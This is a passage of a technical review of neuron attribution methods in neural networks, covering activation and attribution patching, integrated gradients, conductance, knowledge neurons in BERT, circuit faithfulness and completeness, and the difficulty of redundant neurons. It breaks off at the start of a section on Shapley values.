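# Approximation and search in neuron attribution for deep networks

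## What it means to credit a neuron, and why it has to be estimated

Neuron attribution is the attempt to identify which internal units of a trained neural network produced a given output, and how much each unit contributed. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey of work on language networks, list several practical uses: controlling a system through the neurons behind a prediction, adapting a network to a new domain, and speeding up a network by dropping neurons that do little. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, are more concerned with oversight, because a faithful account of the internals might reveal reasoning steps that don't appear in a model's written output.

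Each layer of a network turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one entry in such a list, and its activation is the number it holds on a particular input. In a transformer, the architecture of today's language models, attention layers carry information between tokens (words or pieces of words), while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately. An MLP expands its input into a longer hidden list, applies a nonlinear function to the entries and then compresses the result. Recent papers usually use "neuron" to mean an entry of that hidden list, though the survey used it for one dimension of any component. In image networks, the unit is sometimes a whole filter, a pattern detector that the network applies across the picture. Because the same MLP runs at every token, one neuron has as many activations as the prompt has tokens. Arora and colleagues treat each of these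 activations as a separate candidate.

Attribution also needs a single number to explain. A language model outputs a list of logits, which are raw scores for each possible next token, and the metric reduces that list to one number. Arora and colleagues study subject-verb agreement, and after "The parents" their metric is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, preferred the negative log probability of the correct token. They note that a logit difference depends on which wrong answer is chosen, and that this choice is awkward when several continuations are plausible. The choice of metric affects the scores, because a neuron that raises the logits of "are" and "is" by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged but does change the probability of "are".

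### Replacing one activation

A neuron's contribution is always measured against a baseline, which is some other value the neuron might have held. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advised users of their method to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and for handwritten digits they chose an all-zero image, which is the background. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning inside a network, and they consider the neuron's average over a dataset slightly more principled. But Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example of Nanda's in which the joint activations of two neurons lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, a pair of values that no input produces.

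The other common baseline is the neuron's activation on a contrasting input, and inserting that value is called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". An experimenter runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces the chosen activation with the saved one. The later layers recompute, and the experimenter measures how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because both prompts are in English and about a landmark's location, the swap leaves the processing of English and of locations unchanged and isolates whatever depends on the landmark.

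The resulting change in the metric is the neuron's exact effect. The definition of Kramár and colleagues, in slightly simpler notation, is

exact effect of n = metric(clean prompt, with n at its baseline) − metric(clean prompt)

They average this over pairs of prompts and take the absolute value. They acknowledge that averaging makes a neuron that responds to one particular name look minor across the whole dataset, even if it matters a great deal when that name appears.

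"Exact" therefore means exact relative to a stated baseline. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the dependence precise by putting all the baselines on one scale. Let a be the neuron's activation on the clean prompt, a′ its activation on the contrasting prompt and m the midpoint between them. A replacement value v then has the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

which is +1 when nothing changes, 0 at the midpoint and −1 for a full swap. Zero and the dataset average fall wherever the data happen to put them, at a different dose for each prompt. Two studies that "remove" the same neuron with different baselines have applied interventions of different strength, and there is no particular reason to expect their scores to agree.

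Individual neurons are worth studying because a full swap of even one can have a large effect. Ahmad and colleagues asked Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether statements were true or false. When they swapped a single neuron in layer 18 to its value on the opposite statement, the margin between the right and wrong verdicts, summed over the true and false versions, fell by about 53%, from 7.78 to 3.67.

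### Counting the runs

Computing an output from an input takes one forward pass. Measuring a neuron's effect exactly takes another, because changing its activation alters everything downstream. For N neurons and P pairs of prompts, this requires N × P forward passes on top of the unmodified runs. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 2.6 million neurons per token. At a thousand forward passes a second, measuring every effect exactly on that one prompt would take a month.

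A backward pass runs through the computation in reverse and gives the gradient for every neuron at once. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the metric would respond to a tiny change in its activation. Attribution patching estimates a neuron's exact effect by multiplying this gradient by the change from the neuron's actual value to its baseline, assuming that the metric changes linearly. For one pair of prompts, this takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons there are. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) still compare N interventions per prompt with one backward pass in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*.

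Crediting groups of neurons takes far more computation than crediting single neurons. N neurons form about N²/2 pairs, which is more than 10¹⁸ for the 2.7 billion positions in Chinchilla, and 2^N sets of all sizes. Even 300 candidates form more than 10⁹⁰ sets. No improvement in hardware makes it feasible to test them all, so anyone studying groups has to leave nearly all of them unexamined.

### Two neurons, either of which is enough

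A network with two neurons, h1 and h2, shows why groups of neurons cannot be ignored. The metric is min(1, h1 + h2), both neurons are at 1, and the baseline is 0. Shrikumar and colleagues used essentially this network in 2017, with inputs in place of neurons, to show where the attribution methods of the time failed.

| Neurons left at their actual value | Metric | Change from the full network |
|---|---|---|
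| h1 and h2 | 1 | 0 |
| h1 only | 1 | 0 |
| h2 only | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | −1 |

Removing either neuron does not change the metric, because the other still brings the sum up to 1. Removing both lowers the metric by 1. The gradient at the actual point is also 0 for each neuron. The sum there is 2, well beyond the point where the metric stops rising, so a small change to either neuron has no effect.

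This example involves both redundancy and saturation. Redundancy means that each neuron suffices without the other, so removing only one doesn't reveal what the two do together. Saturation means that the metric has levelled off, so its slope at the actual point doesn't predict the effect of a large change. Saturation can occur without redundancy. If h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, the gradient for h1 is still 0, but removing h1 now lowers the metric by the full 1, so a gradient-based estimate is badly wrong. In the original example the estimate is exactly right, because removing either neuron alone has a measured effect of 0.

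The answer also depends on the starting point. If both neurons start at the baseline and one is restored to its actual value, the metric rises from 0 to 1. Removal thus credits each neuron with 0 and restoration credits each with 1, and neither method's credits add up to the 1 that the neurons produced together. Heimersheim and Nanda call the removal experiment noising and the restoration experiment denoising, and they call circuits of this kind OR gates. In an AND gate, such as the metric h1 × h2, removing either neuron lowers the metric by 1, while restoring only one does not change it. An experimenter who runs only one of the two experiments will therefore miss one of the two kinds of gate.

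Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, give a general formula that covers both experiments. They write about input variables, but it carries over to neurons:

score of i = sum over all sets S without i of w(S) × [F(S with i) − F(S)]

F(S) is the metric when only the neurons in S keep their actual values, and w(S) is the weight that a method gives to that set. Removal puts all the weight on the set of all other neurons, and restoration puts it all on the empty set. Shapley values spread the weight over every set so that the scores add up to the total change, a property called conservation. Integrated gradients also satisfy conservation, by averaging gradients between the baseline and the actual value. Exact single effects do not, as in the example, where both effects are 0 but the total change is 1.

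### Redundancy in trained networks

Philosophers of causation call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes that would each have been enough alone. If two stones hit a bottle at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it, then neither counts as a cause on a simple counterfactual test, because the bottle would have broken without it. Mueller argued that interventions on single components must systematically miss such causes, but conceded that nobody had yet documented strictly simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. The effects of components with the same job usually add together, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

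Researchers already knew that some components act as backups, taking over when another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these backups and cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. The original component then still shows about 30% of its effect, so an experimenter will often find it. The two-neuron example is the limiting case, in which the backup makes up for all of the loss.

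One well-studied behaviour comes close to that limit. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, which are parts of an attention layer and larger than neurons, help produce the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

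Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on the intact network sometimes cannot identify a backup. Suppose the two-neuron example had a third neuron, h3, also at 1, that does not enter the metric. Its activation, gradient and single effect would be identical to those of h1, so any score computed from those three quantities must give the useful neuron and the idle one the same value. They differ only after h2 is removed, when removing h1 lowers the metric by 1 and removing h3 still has no effect. Their method therefore ranks candidates by how much their effect grows once a known set is removed. On the GPT-2 task it separated the backup heads from the others with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network. However, the analyst must already know which set to remove.

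Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups are dormant. Across four language models, they examined 81 directions downstream of the neurons that carry a true-or-false verdict, many of them single MLP neurons, and found that 68 respond linearly to the loss of the verdict signal. Of these, 52 oppose the verdict in the intact network and oppose it less as the signal weakens, which looks like compensation. If that account holds more widely, attribution is somewhat easier than the two-neuron example implies, because many compensating neurons would have a measurable negative effect in the intact network. But some of the directions they examined have no effect in the intact network, and the effect of the main neurons is still understated either way.

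### Estimation error and search error

Attribution can go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. The first is estimation error, which Zhang and colleagues and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) both define as a neuron's exact effect minus its estimated effect. When h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, the gradient estimate of h1's effect is 0 but the exact effect is −1, so the estimation error is −1. More computation on that neuron removes the error. In this example, one forward pass with h1 at its baseline gives the exact effect.

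Search error arises when a researcher never examines the best neurons or the best set of neurons. In the original example, with both neurons at 1, the estimation error is 0 for each neuron, but a researcher who measures them only one at a time still misses that the pair accounts for the entire metric. Finding this requires an experiment that removes both neurons together.

The distinction matters for the usual safeguard, which Kramár and colleagues call verification. They rank all neurons by a quick estimate, then work down the list and measure the exact effect of each one. This removes false positives, neurons with a high estimate and a small effect, as soon as they are measured. It can miss false negatives, which have a large effect but a low estimate, because they may be too far down the list to be measured. Eliminating false negatives with certainty would require measuring every neuron,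 which the estimate was supposed to avoid. Verification also doesn't address redundancy, because it would correctly find that h1 and h2 each have an effect of 0.

These methods aim to estimate the exact effect of single neurons, so a method can do this accurately and still inherit the limitations of that measure. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that when later components compensate for a change to an earlier one, activation patching itself understates the earlier component's contribution, and that their evaluation does not count such cases as failures.

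### Scores for neurons and measures for sets

Researchers often want a circuit rather than a list of scores: a small set of neurons that together produce the behaviour. The obvious recipe, which Arora and colleagues follow, is to rank the neurons and keep the k highest. Judging the outcome requires experiments on the set as a whole. Let M be the full network, C the circuit and m the metric, averaged over prompts. Write m(C) for the metric when every neuron outside C sits at its baseline, m(M without C) for the metric when the members of C do, and m(∅) for the metric when all neurons do. Then

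faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness(C) = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Arora and colleagues use each neuron's average as the baseline. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1, because it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and completeness 0, because removing it eliminates the behaviour. Despite the name, high completeness is bad. Values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, faithfulness exceeds 1 if the neurons left out were suppressing the behaviour. Some papers use "completeness" to mean conservation, a different property.

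For the metric min(1, h1 + h2) the two measures come apart as far as they can.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| h1 alone | 1 | 1 |
| h2 alone | 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 0 |

h1 alone gets a perfect faithfulness score, so a researcher who uses only that measure and wants the smallest possible circuit will choose it over the correct answer. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule for connections between components. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs only one branch of each OR gate, while completeness requires all of them. For AND gates, faithfulness requires every branch and completeness only one. With the metric h1 × h2, for example, the circuit consisting of h1 alone has a completeness of 0, which is a perfect score, and a faithfulness of 0, which is the worst possible, so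 researchers need to check both measures.

A greedy search that starts with both neurons and discards any whose removal makes no difference will discard whichever of h1 and h2 it tests first. It must then keep the other, so the circuit it finds depends on the order of the search. Chen and colleagues name incompleteness as a source of the variation between runs of circuit-finding methods.

The completeness formula is itself a compromise. Chen and colleagues recount that the original definition required the circuit and the full network to behave alike after the removal of any subset of the circuit. A circuit of k neurons has 2^k subsets, so experimenters could only sample them, and later authors worried that the samples were too small to be reliable. The formula instead removes the whole circuit once, which takes much less computation but is a weaker test because it doesn't show how the computation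 is divided among the circuit's neurons.

Accurate scores do not guarantee a good set of neurons. Zhang and colleagues note that their low average error on single effects does not imply that the top neurons form a faithful circuit. In the two-neuron case, the scores are exact but give no reason to include either neuron. A good set doesn't require accurate scores either, since multiplying every score by ten would make the scores inaccurate but leave the ranking, and hence the circuit, unchanged. So when a paper reports that its method is better, readers have to check whether the method gets closer to the exact effects, is better at finding the largest ones, or is better at assembling a set.

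### The problem as a survey put it in 2021

In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues described much of this difficulty before most of the methods for large language models existed. They distinguished focused neurons, which carry a concept alone, from group neurons, which carry it in combination, and observed that the methods of the time largely ignored interaction between neurons. Finding groups by ablation means trying all combinations, which they described as NP-hard and computationally intractable.

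The survey lists the shortcuts that researchers had tried. Some removed one unit at a time. Others used beam search, which extends a handful of promising partial sets at each step, or trained an adjustable mask over the units by gradient descent. Another group clustered neurons with correlated activations and removed each cluster as a block. Sajjad and colleagues wrote that all of these are approximations and "may incur search errors". The errors differ by method. Removing one unit at a time misses h1 and h2, whereas clustering would catch the pair only if the two neurons tend to be active together.

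The survey's other criticism was that nobody could tell which method was right. There were no standard benchmarks and no gold annotations (agreed lists of the neurons responsible for a given behaviour), so even studies of the same model were not comparable. Evaluations also tended to resemble the methods they tested, with classifiers used to evaluate neurons that had been selected using classifiers. Part of this has changed. Kramár and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues check their estimates against exact effects, and Arora and colleagues use a shared benchmark for subject-verb agreement. Estimates for single neurons can therefore be checked against a definite answer, provided one accepts the baseline. There is still no reference answer for sets of neurons. Faithfulness and completeness measure the circuit that was found, and a high score does not rule out a smaller or better circuit that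 nobody tried.

For group search, Sajjad and colleagues suggested evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate sets, score each set as a whole, and build new candidates by altering and recombining the best. They argued that these algorithms make no assumption about the underlying distribution of the features and had worked well for selecting features in other problems. They could help find redundant neurons, because scoring whole sets by the damage their removal does would reveal the full damage of 1 once a candidate contained both h1 and h2. Until then, the scores would be no more informative than a ranking of single neurons.

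## Gradients summed along a path: conductance and knowledge neurons

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, devised integrated gradients to cope with saturation, by averaging the gradient over all the points between a baseline and the actual value. They designed the method for a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Input i receives the score

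IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the metric, x the actual input and x′ the baseline input (for images, usually all black). As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves along the straight line from x′ to x.

The simplest example in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" amounts to the metric min(1, x), with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. The gradient at 2 is 0, but along the path from 0 to 2 the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the metric.

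Other paths from x′ to x also satisfy conservation but divide the credit differently. The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to inputs that play the same role and have the same values. If the metric is min(x1, x2), with baselines of 0 and actual values of x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, the straight line gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the line. Moving the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, and averaging over the two orders, gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

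In practice a sum over m steps replaces the integral:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports the original guidance that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral. Later measurements differ. In hidden layers of image networks, *Visual-TCAV* (2024) found that 20 steps ranked concepts almost exactly as 300 steps did, with a rank correlation above 0.998. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated the integral exactly, for networks whose gradient is constant between breakpoints, and found the usual sum off by 25 to 45%. On language models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) needed about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and used 1,000 for Qwen. The results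 probably differ partly because the studies measured different things, since a ranking can settle long before the values do. Conservation allows a check that takes little compute. If the scores do not add up to the known total change, there are too few steps.

### From inputs to hidden neurons

Inputs affect the metric only through the layers in between, so it is possible to ask how much of the credit flows through a particular neuron. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call this quantity conductance. Their derivation starts from the chain rule, which splits the gradient for input i into one term for each neuron y_j of a hidden layer:

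∂F/∂x_i = Σ_j ∂F/∂y_j × ∂y_j/∂x_i

Substituting this into the formula for integrated gradients breaks the score of input i into one piece per neuron. Adding up the pieces that belong to neuron y, over all inputs, gives its total conductance:

Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂x_i dα

This only regroups the original credit, so the total conductances of any one layer also add up to F(x) − F(x′). But computing the formula required extra gradient operators in TensorFlow and scaled so badly that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images.

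Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over inputs is unnecessary. As α increases, input i changes at the rate x_i − x′_i. The sum of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂y/∂x_i over all inputs is therefore just the rate at which y itself changes, dy/dα, and the total conductance becomes

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα

With n steps, this is approximately

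Cond(y) ≈ Σ (∂F/∂y at step k) × (y at step k − y at step k−1), for k = 1 to n

Each step requires only the neuron's activation and an ordinary gradient, and one backward pass computes the gradients for the whole layer. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje named this version Neuron Integrated Gradients. It applies integrated gradients to the hidden layer, but along a path that is usually curved, because the activations do not move in a straight line when the inputs do.

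Conductance can differ from the exact effect when a neuron's value doesn't follow a straight line along the path. Suppose a neuron rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the path and falls back to 0 during the second. Its actual and baseline values are both 0, so replacing one with the other changes nothing and its exact effect is 0. But if the metric's slope with respect to the neuron is 3 on the way up and 1 on the way down, the neuron's conductance is 3 − 1 = 2.

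Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with single ablations in an image classifier, using whole filters as units. For each image, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, switched each one off and measured the fall in the predicted class's score. The correlation between conductance and these falls was 0.79. When they repeated the process with the filter's gradient times its activation, the correlation was 0.92. They attribute the higher correlation to the test, because removing one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient. The baseline may also have favored gradient times activation, which assumes a baseline of zero, the value a filter takes when switched off. Conductance instead starts from the filter's value on a baseline image.

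Conductance was better than gradient times activation at picking filters that identify a class. Across four sets of five classes, a classifier built on five filters chosen by conductance was right 69% of the time, compared with 57% for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the accuracies were 88% and 84%. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of 5,484, changed the network's prediction.

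### A test on handwritten digits

Shrikumar and colleagues compared Neuron Integrated Gradients with DeepLIFT, the method from Shrikumar's 2017 paper with Greenside and Kundaje. DeepLIFT also compares an input with a baseline and satisfies conservation, but it makes a single backward pass through the network instead of following a path. Its Rescale rule replaces the gradient of each nonlinear unit with the unit's total change in output divided by its total change in input. A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative influences on a unit separately to handle cases where they cancel. By default, DeepLIFT uses Rescale for convolutional layers and RevealCancel for fully connected ones. DeepLIFT is faster than integrated gradients, but it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function if their internal structure differs. Integrated gradients gives both networks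 the same scores because it depends only on the function.

The network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and the baseline was an all-black image. In each of two convolutional layers, the experimenters simultaneously reset the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their baseline values to those values. The metric was the top class's score before the softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities), minus the average score over all classes. The error was the absolute difference between the actual change in this metric and the change predicted by the sum of the neurons' attribution scores.

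| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| Gradient × difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 did not reduce the error, so the error did not come from using too few steps. The path method divides up the effect of resetting a whole layer, and its scores for a tenth of the layer need not add up to the effect of resetting that tenth. DeepLIFT's default rules reduced the error by 8% in the first layer and 43% in the second. This advantage almost disappeared with Rescale alone, which suggests that RevealCancel produced the gain. The simple product of gradient and difference,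 which is attribution patching with the black image as the contrasting input, matched the path method in about a fortieth of the running time. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this result, because the product fails under saturation and they deliberately chose a metric that avoids saturation. They also say that better batching would speed up their path method.

The test measures only estimation error, because the experimenters chose the neurons by how far their activations had moved and no method had to search for the important ones.

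### Moving neurons together or alone

Path scores can also credit redundant neurons, provided the neurons move together. In the earlier example with the metric min(1, h1 + h2), if both neurons rise from 0 to 1 at the same rate, their sum reaches 1 halfway along the path. The gradient for each neuron is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Each neuron receives a score of 1/2, and the scores add up to the metric's total change of 1.

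If h2 stays at 1 while h1 moves alone, the sum never drops below 1, so the gradient for h1 is 0 throughout and its score is 0. In general, when only one neuron moves, the integral of its gradient is exactly the difference in the metric between the two ends of the path, which is the neuron's exact effect with the sign reversed. A single forward pass measures the same thing without gradients. A path is therefore worth computing only when many neurons move along it at once. The scores are then shares of a joint effect, and a neuron's score need not equal the effect of ablating it alone.

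### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, brought path scores to language models. They studied BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, and looked for the MLP neurons behind individual facts. Given "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, the metric is the probability of "Dublin". They score the neurons at the position of the blank by this formula, where w is a neuron's activation and P(αw) the probability when the neuron is set to αw:

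Attr = w × ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw)/∂w dα

They approximate it with 20 steps. The baseline is an activation of zero rather than the neuron's value on some other input.

As written, the formula moves one neuron and leaves the rest alone, so the score would estimate the effect of an ordinary ablation but take more computation than the ablation itself. The reported running time suggests that the computation worked differently. BERT-base has 36,864 MLP neurons, 3,072 in each of 12 layers. Moving each one separately through 20 steps on nine prompts would take about 6.6 million gradient evaluations, yet Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds per fact on the graphics cards of the time. Moving a whole layer at once takes only 2,160 evaluations, which is consistent with that time. If they did move whole layers, their scores behave like the 1/2 in the two-neuron example rather than the 0.

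"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" selects neurons in two stages. For each prompt, it keeps the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score. It then compares different wordings of the same fact, about nine on average, and keeps only the neurons that pass in a required share of them, on the assumption that neurons that respond to syntax or a particular word will fail when the wording changes. The required share starts at 70%, and the paper adjusts it for each relation (such as "capital of") until the average number of neurons per fact is between 2 and 5.

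An average of 4.13 neurons per fact remained. The procedure guarantees a figure like this, so it doesn't show how compactly a network stores a fact, though it is often taken to. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Ranking neurons by activation alone gave 2.85 and 1.92, so that ranking mostly picked neurons that are active whatever the question.

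Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Doing the same to neurons chosen by activation changed the probability by −1.47% and −1.27%, respectively. Four neurons out of nearly 37,000 therefore affect the answer, but about 71% of the probability remains without them. Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by changing the output weights of these neurons. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons. They acknowledge that interactions between knowledge neurons remain underexplored.

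### Do these neurons hold knowledge?

Sajjad and colleagues pointed out that attribution can identify the neurons behind a prediction without showing what those neurons have learned. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed this point in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* by applying the same procedure to grammar. They looked for the neurons BERT uses to choose between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" before a noun. One neuron appeared in every plural pair of determiner and noun, and another appeared in 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". These grammatical choices were about as localised as facts by the measures Dai and colleagues used.

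Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "these" and "several" less likely, along with "scattered", which can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but usually goes with a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of which words tend to occur together, which they call "token expression patterns", and not knowledge. They also found the effects too weak to control the model. Suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the grammatical choices, and in an earlier evaluation they cite, the method succeeded in between 1.66% and 47.86% of factual edits.

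The weak effects refute less than they seem to, since Dai and colleagues had already reported that most of the probability survives. A score can be accurate for a neuron whose effect is small. The objection about word patterns is more serious, because it undermines the inference from "this neuron raises the probability of Dublin", which is all the scores support, to "this neuron stores the capital of Ireland".

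*Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a reply. It keeps neurons as the unit but drops the idea that they belong to facts. The paper tests whether different wordings of a fact lead to the same neurons. In Llama 3 8B, all three attribution methods tried classified 77% of facts as inconsistent. For these facts, erasing the neurons found with one wording barely affected the others, with a generalisation score of 0.04 out of 1. Erasing all the neurons found across the wordings raised the score to 0.40 but more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen, Cao and colleagues propose that knowledge neurons belong to the question asked, and that attention selects among them. Choosing neurons with high and steady scores across wordings gave a generalisation score of 0.30 with only a 9% rise in perplexity. All three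 attribution methods derive from integrated gradients, so some of the inconsistency could be shared estimation error.

Other researchers have abandoned the neuron as the unit of analysis. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that facts are spread thinly over neurons that each serve several facts. It prefers features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of many rarely active components.

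*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) conflicts most sharply with the original result. It applied the method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points across 20 prompts, with increases on 17 of them. Many of the same neurons appeared for nearly every fact, and Balogh interprets them as general machinery that pushes the model towards common function words. Zeroing neurons with positive scores should have lowered the probability, so either the ranking included neurons with a negative effect or the scores were badly wrong for the 20 neurons as a group. The experiment used 20 neurons per prompt in one layer, whereas Dai and colleagues kept about four that had survived the comparison of wordings. Balogh leaves open whether the finding extends to BERT.

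Researchers still use path scores to find neurons to suppress. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) applies them to the gap between the probabilities of a stereotyped and a less stereotyped answer. Suppressing the neurons found this way reduced a bias score by 85% in Llama 3.1 8B, 22% in Gemma 3 4B and 26% in Olmo 3 7B. Suppressing neurons chosen by their activation patterns reduced it by 20%, 1% and 5%. The comparison favours gradients over activations, as it did in BERT. But a model that picks at random between the two people in a question gets a bias score of about 0, so a large fall could partly reflect damage to the model.

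### One gradient in place of the path

Even 20 steps per example become expensive in models with billions of parameters. Arora and colleagues replace the path with a single modified backward pass, called RelP. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, a study from June 2026, use a plain one. Their score for a neuron with activation h is

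A = h × ∂P/∂h

where P is the probability of the target output. Apart from its sign, this is attribution patching with a baseline of zero. They averaged the score over training examples for each of seven tasks, three of them legal, and did so in seven open models. They then set the top 0.5% of units to zero, including units inside attention layers, and measured accuracy on separate test questions. A selection of the results shows the range:

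| Model and task | Accuracy, unmodified (%) | Top 0.5% suppressed (%) | Random units suppressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, Chinese law | 68.4 | 0.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Swiss law exams | 14.2 | 1.4 | 43.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swiss law exams | 39.8 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese law | 25.0 | 0.0 | 46.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, physical common sense | 11.2 | 23.1 | 38.9 |

In nearly every case, suppressing the selected units reduced accuracy almost to zero. Onami and colleagues conclude that suppressing random units leaves performance almost unchanged. This fairly describes Qwen3-14B on most tasks, but elsewhere random suppression changed accuracy by 20 or 30 points in either direction, so the measurements are much noisier than the conclusion implies.

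After suppression, six of the seven models scored below 3% on the common-sense task. The task offers two options, so a model that had lost all relevant knowledge could still guess right half the time. These six models had probably stopped producing usable answers, which suggests that the top 0.5% includes units that the model needs for any task.

The overlap between tasks supports this reading. In Llama 3.1 8B, all seven tasks shared 2,055 of the 5,570 selected units, though in GPT-OSS-20B they shared none. When the researchers excluded the shared units, suppression reduced accuracy mainly on the task the neurons were selected for, which is their best evidence for task-specific neurons. The three legal benchmarks, which cover China, the United States and Switzerland, overlapped relatively strongly, and in three models accuracy on all three showed a weak tendency to fall together. However,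 the sets are large. Suppressing fewer than 100 units usually had little effect, and accuracy clearly declined between 100 and 1,000.

Replacing the path with a single product of activation and gradient loses conservation and the protection against saturation. Both neurons in the metric min(1, h1 + h2) get a score of 0 instead of 1/2. The product can also overshoot, as Dhamdhere and colleagues warned. If the metric is max(h − 1, 0) and h is 1.1, the gradient is 1 and the product is 1.1, while a path from zero gives 0.1, the metric's actual value. Suppressing thousands of units at once would not reveal these errors, because it tests the whole set rather than the individual scores.

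A single gradient did as well as the path on the digits and better in the filter ablations, but both comparisons measured class scores before the softmax. Onami and colleagues use the probability after it, which saturates, so the earlier results may not justify the shortcut here. A probability P responds to its own logit at the rate P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when P is 0.99. The examples on which the model is most certain of the right answer therefore add the least to a neuron's average score.

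## Shapley values found with a bandit search in an image network

Redundant neurons can also share credit without any use of gradients. An experimenter sets every neuron to its baseline, restores the neurons one at a time in some order, and credits each with the resulting change in the metric. A neuron's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the measure in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members, and Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied it to the filters of large image networks. In the earlier notation, where F(S) is the metric with only the neurons in S intact,

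φ_i = average over all orders of [F(neurons before i, with i) − F(neurons before i)]

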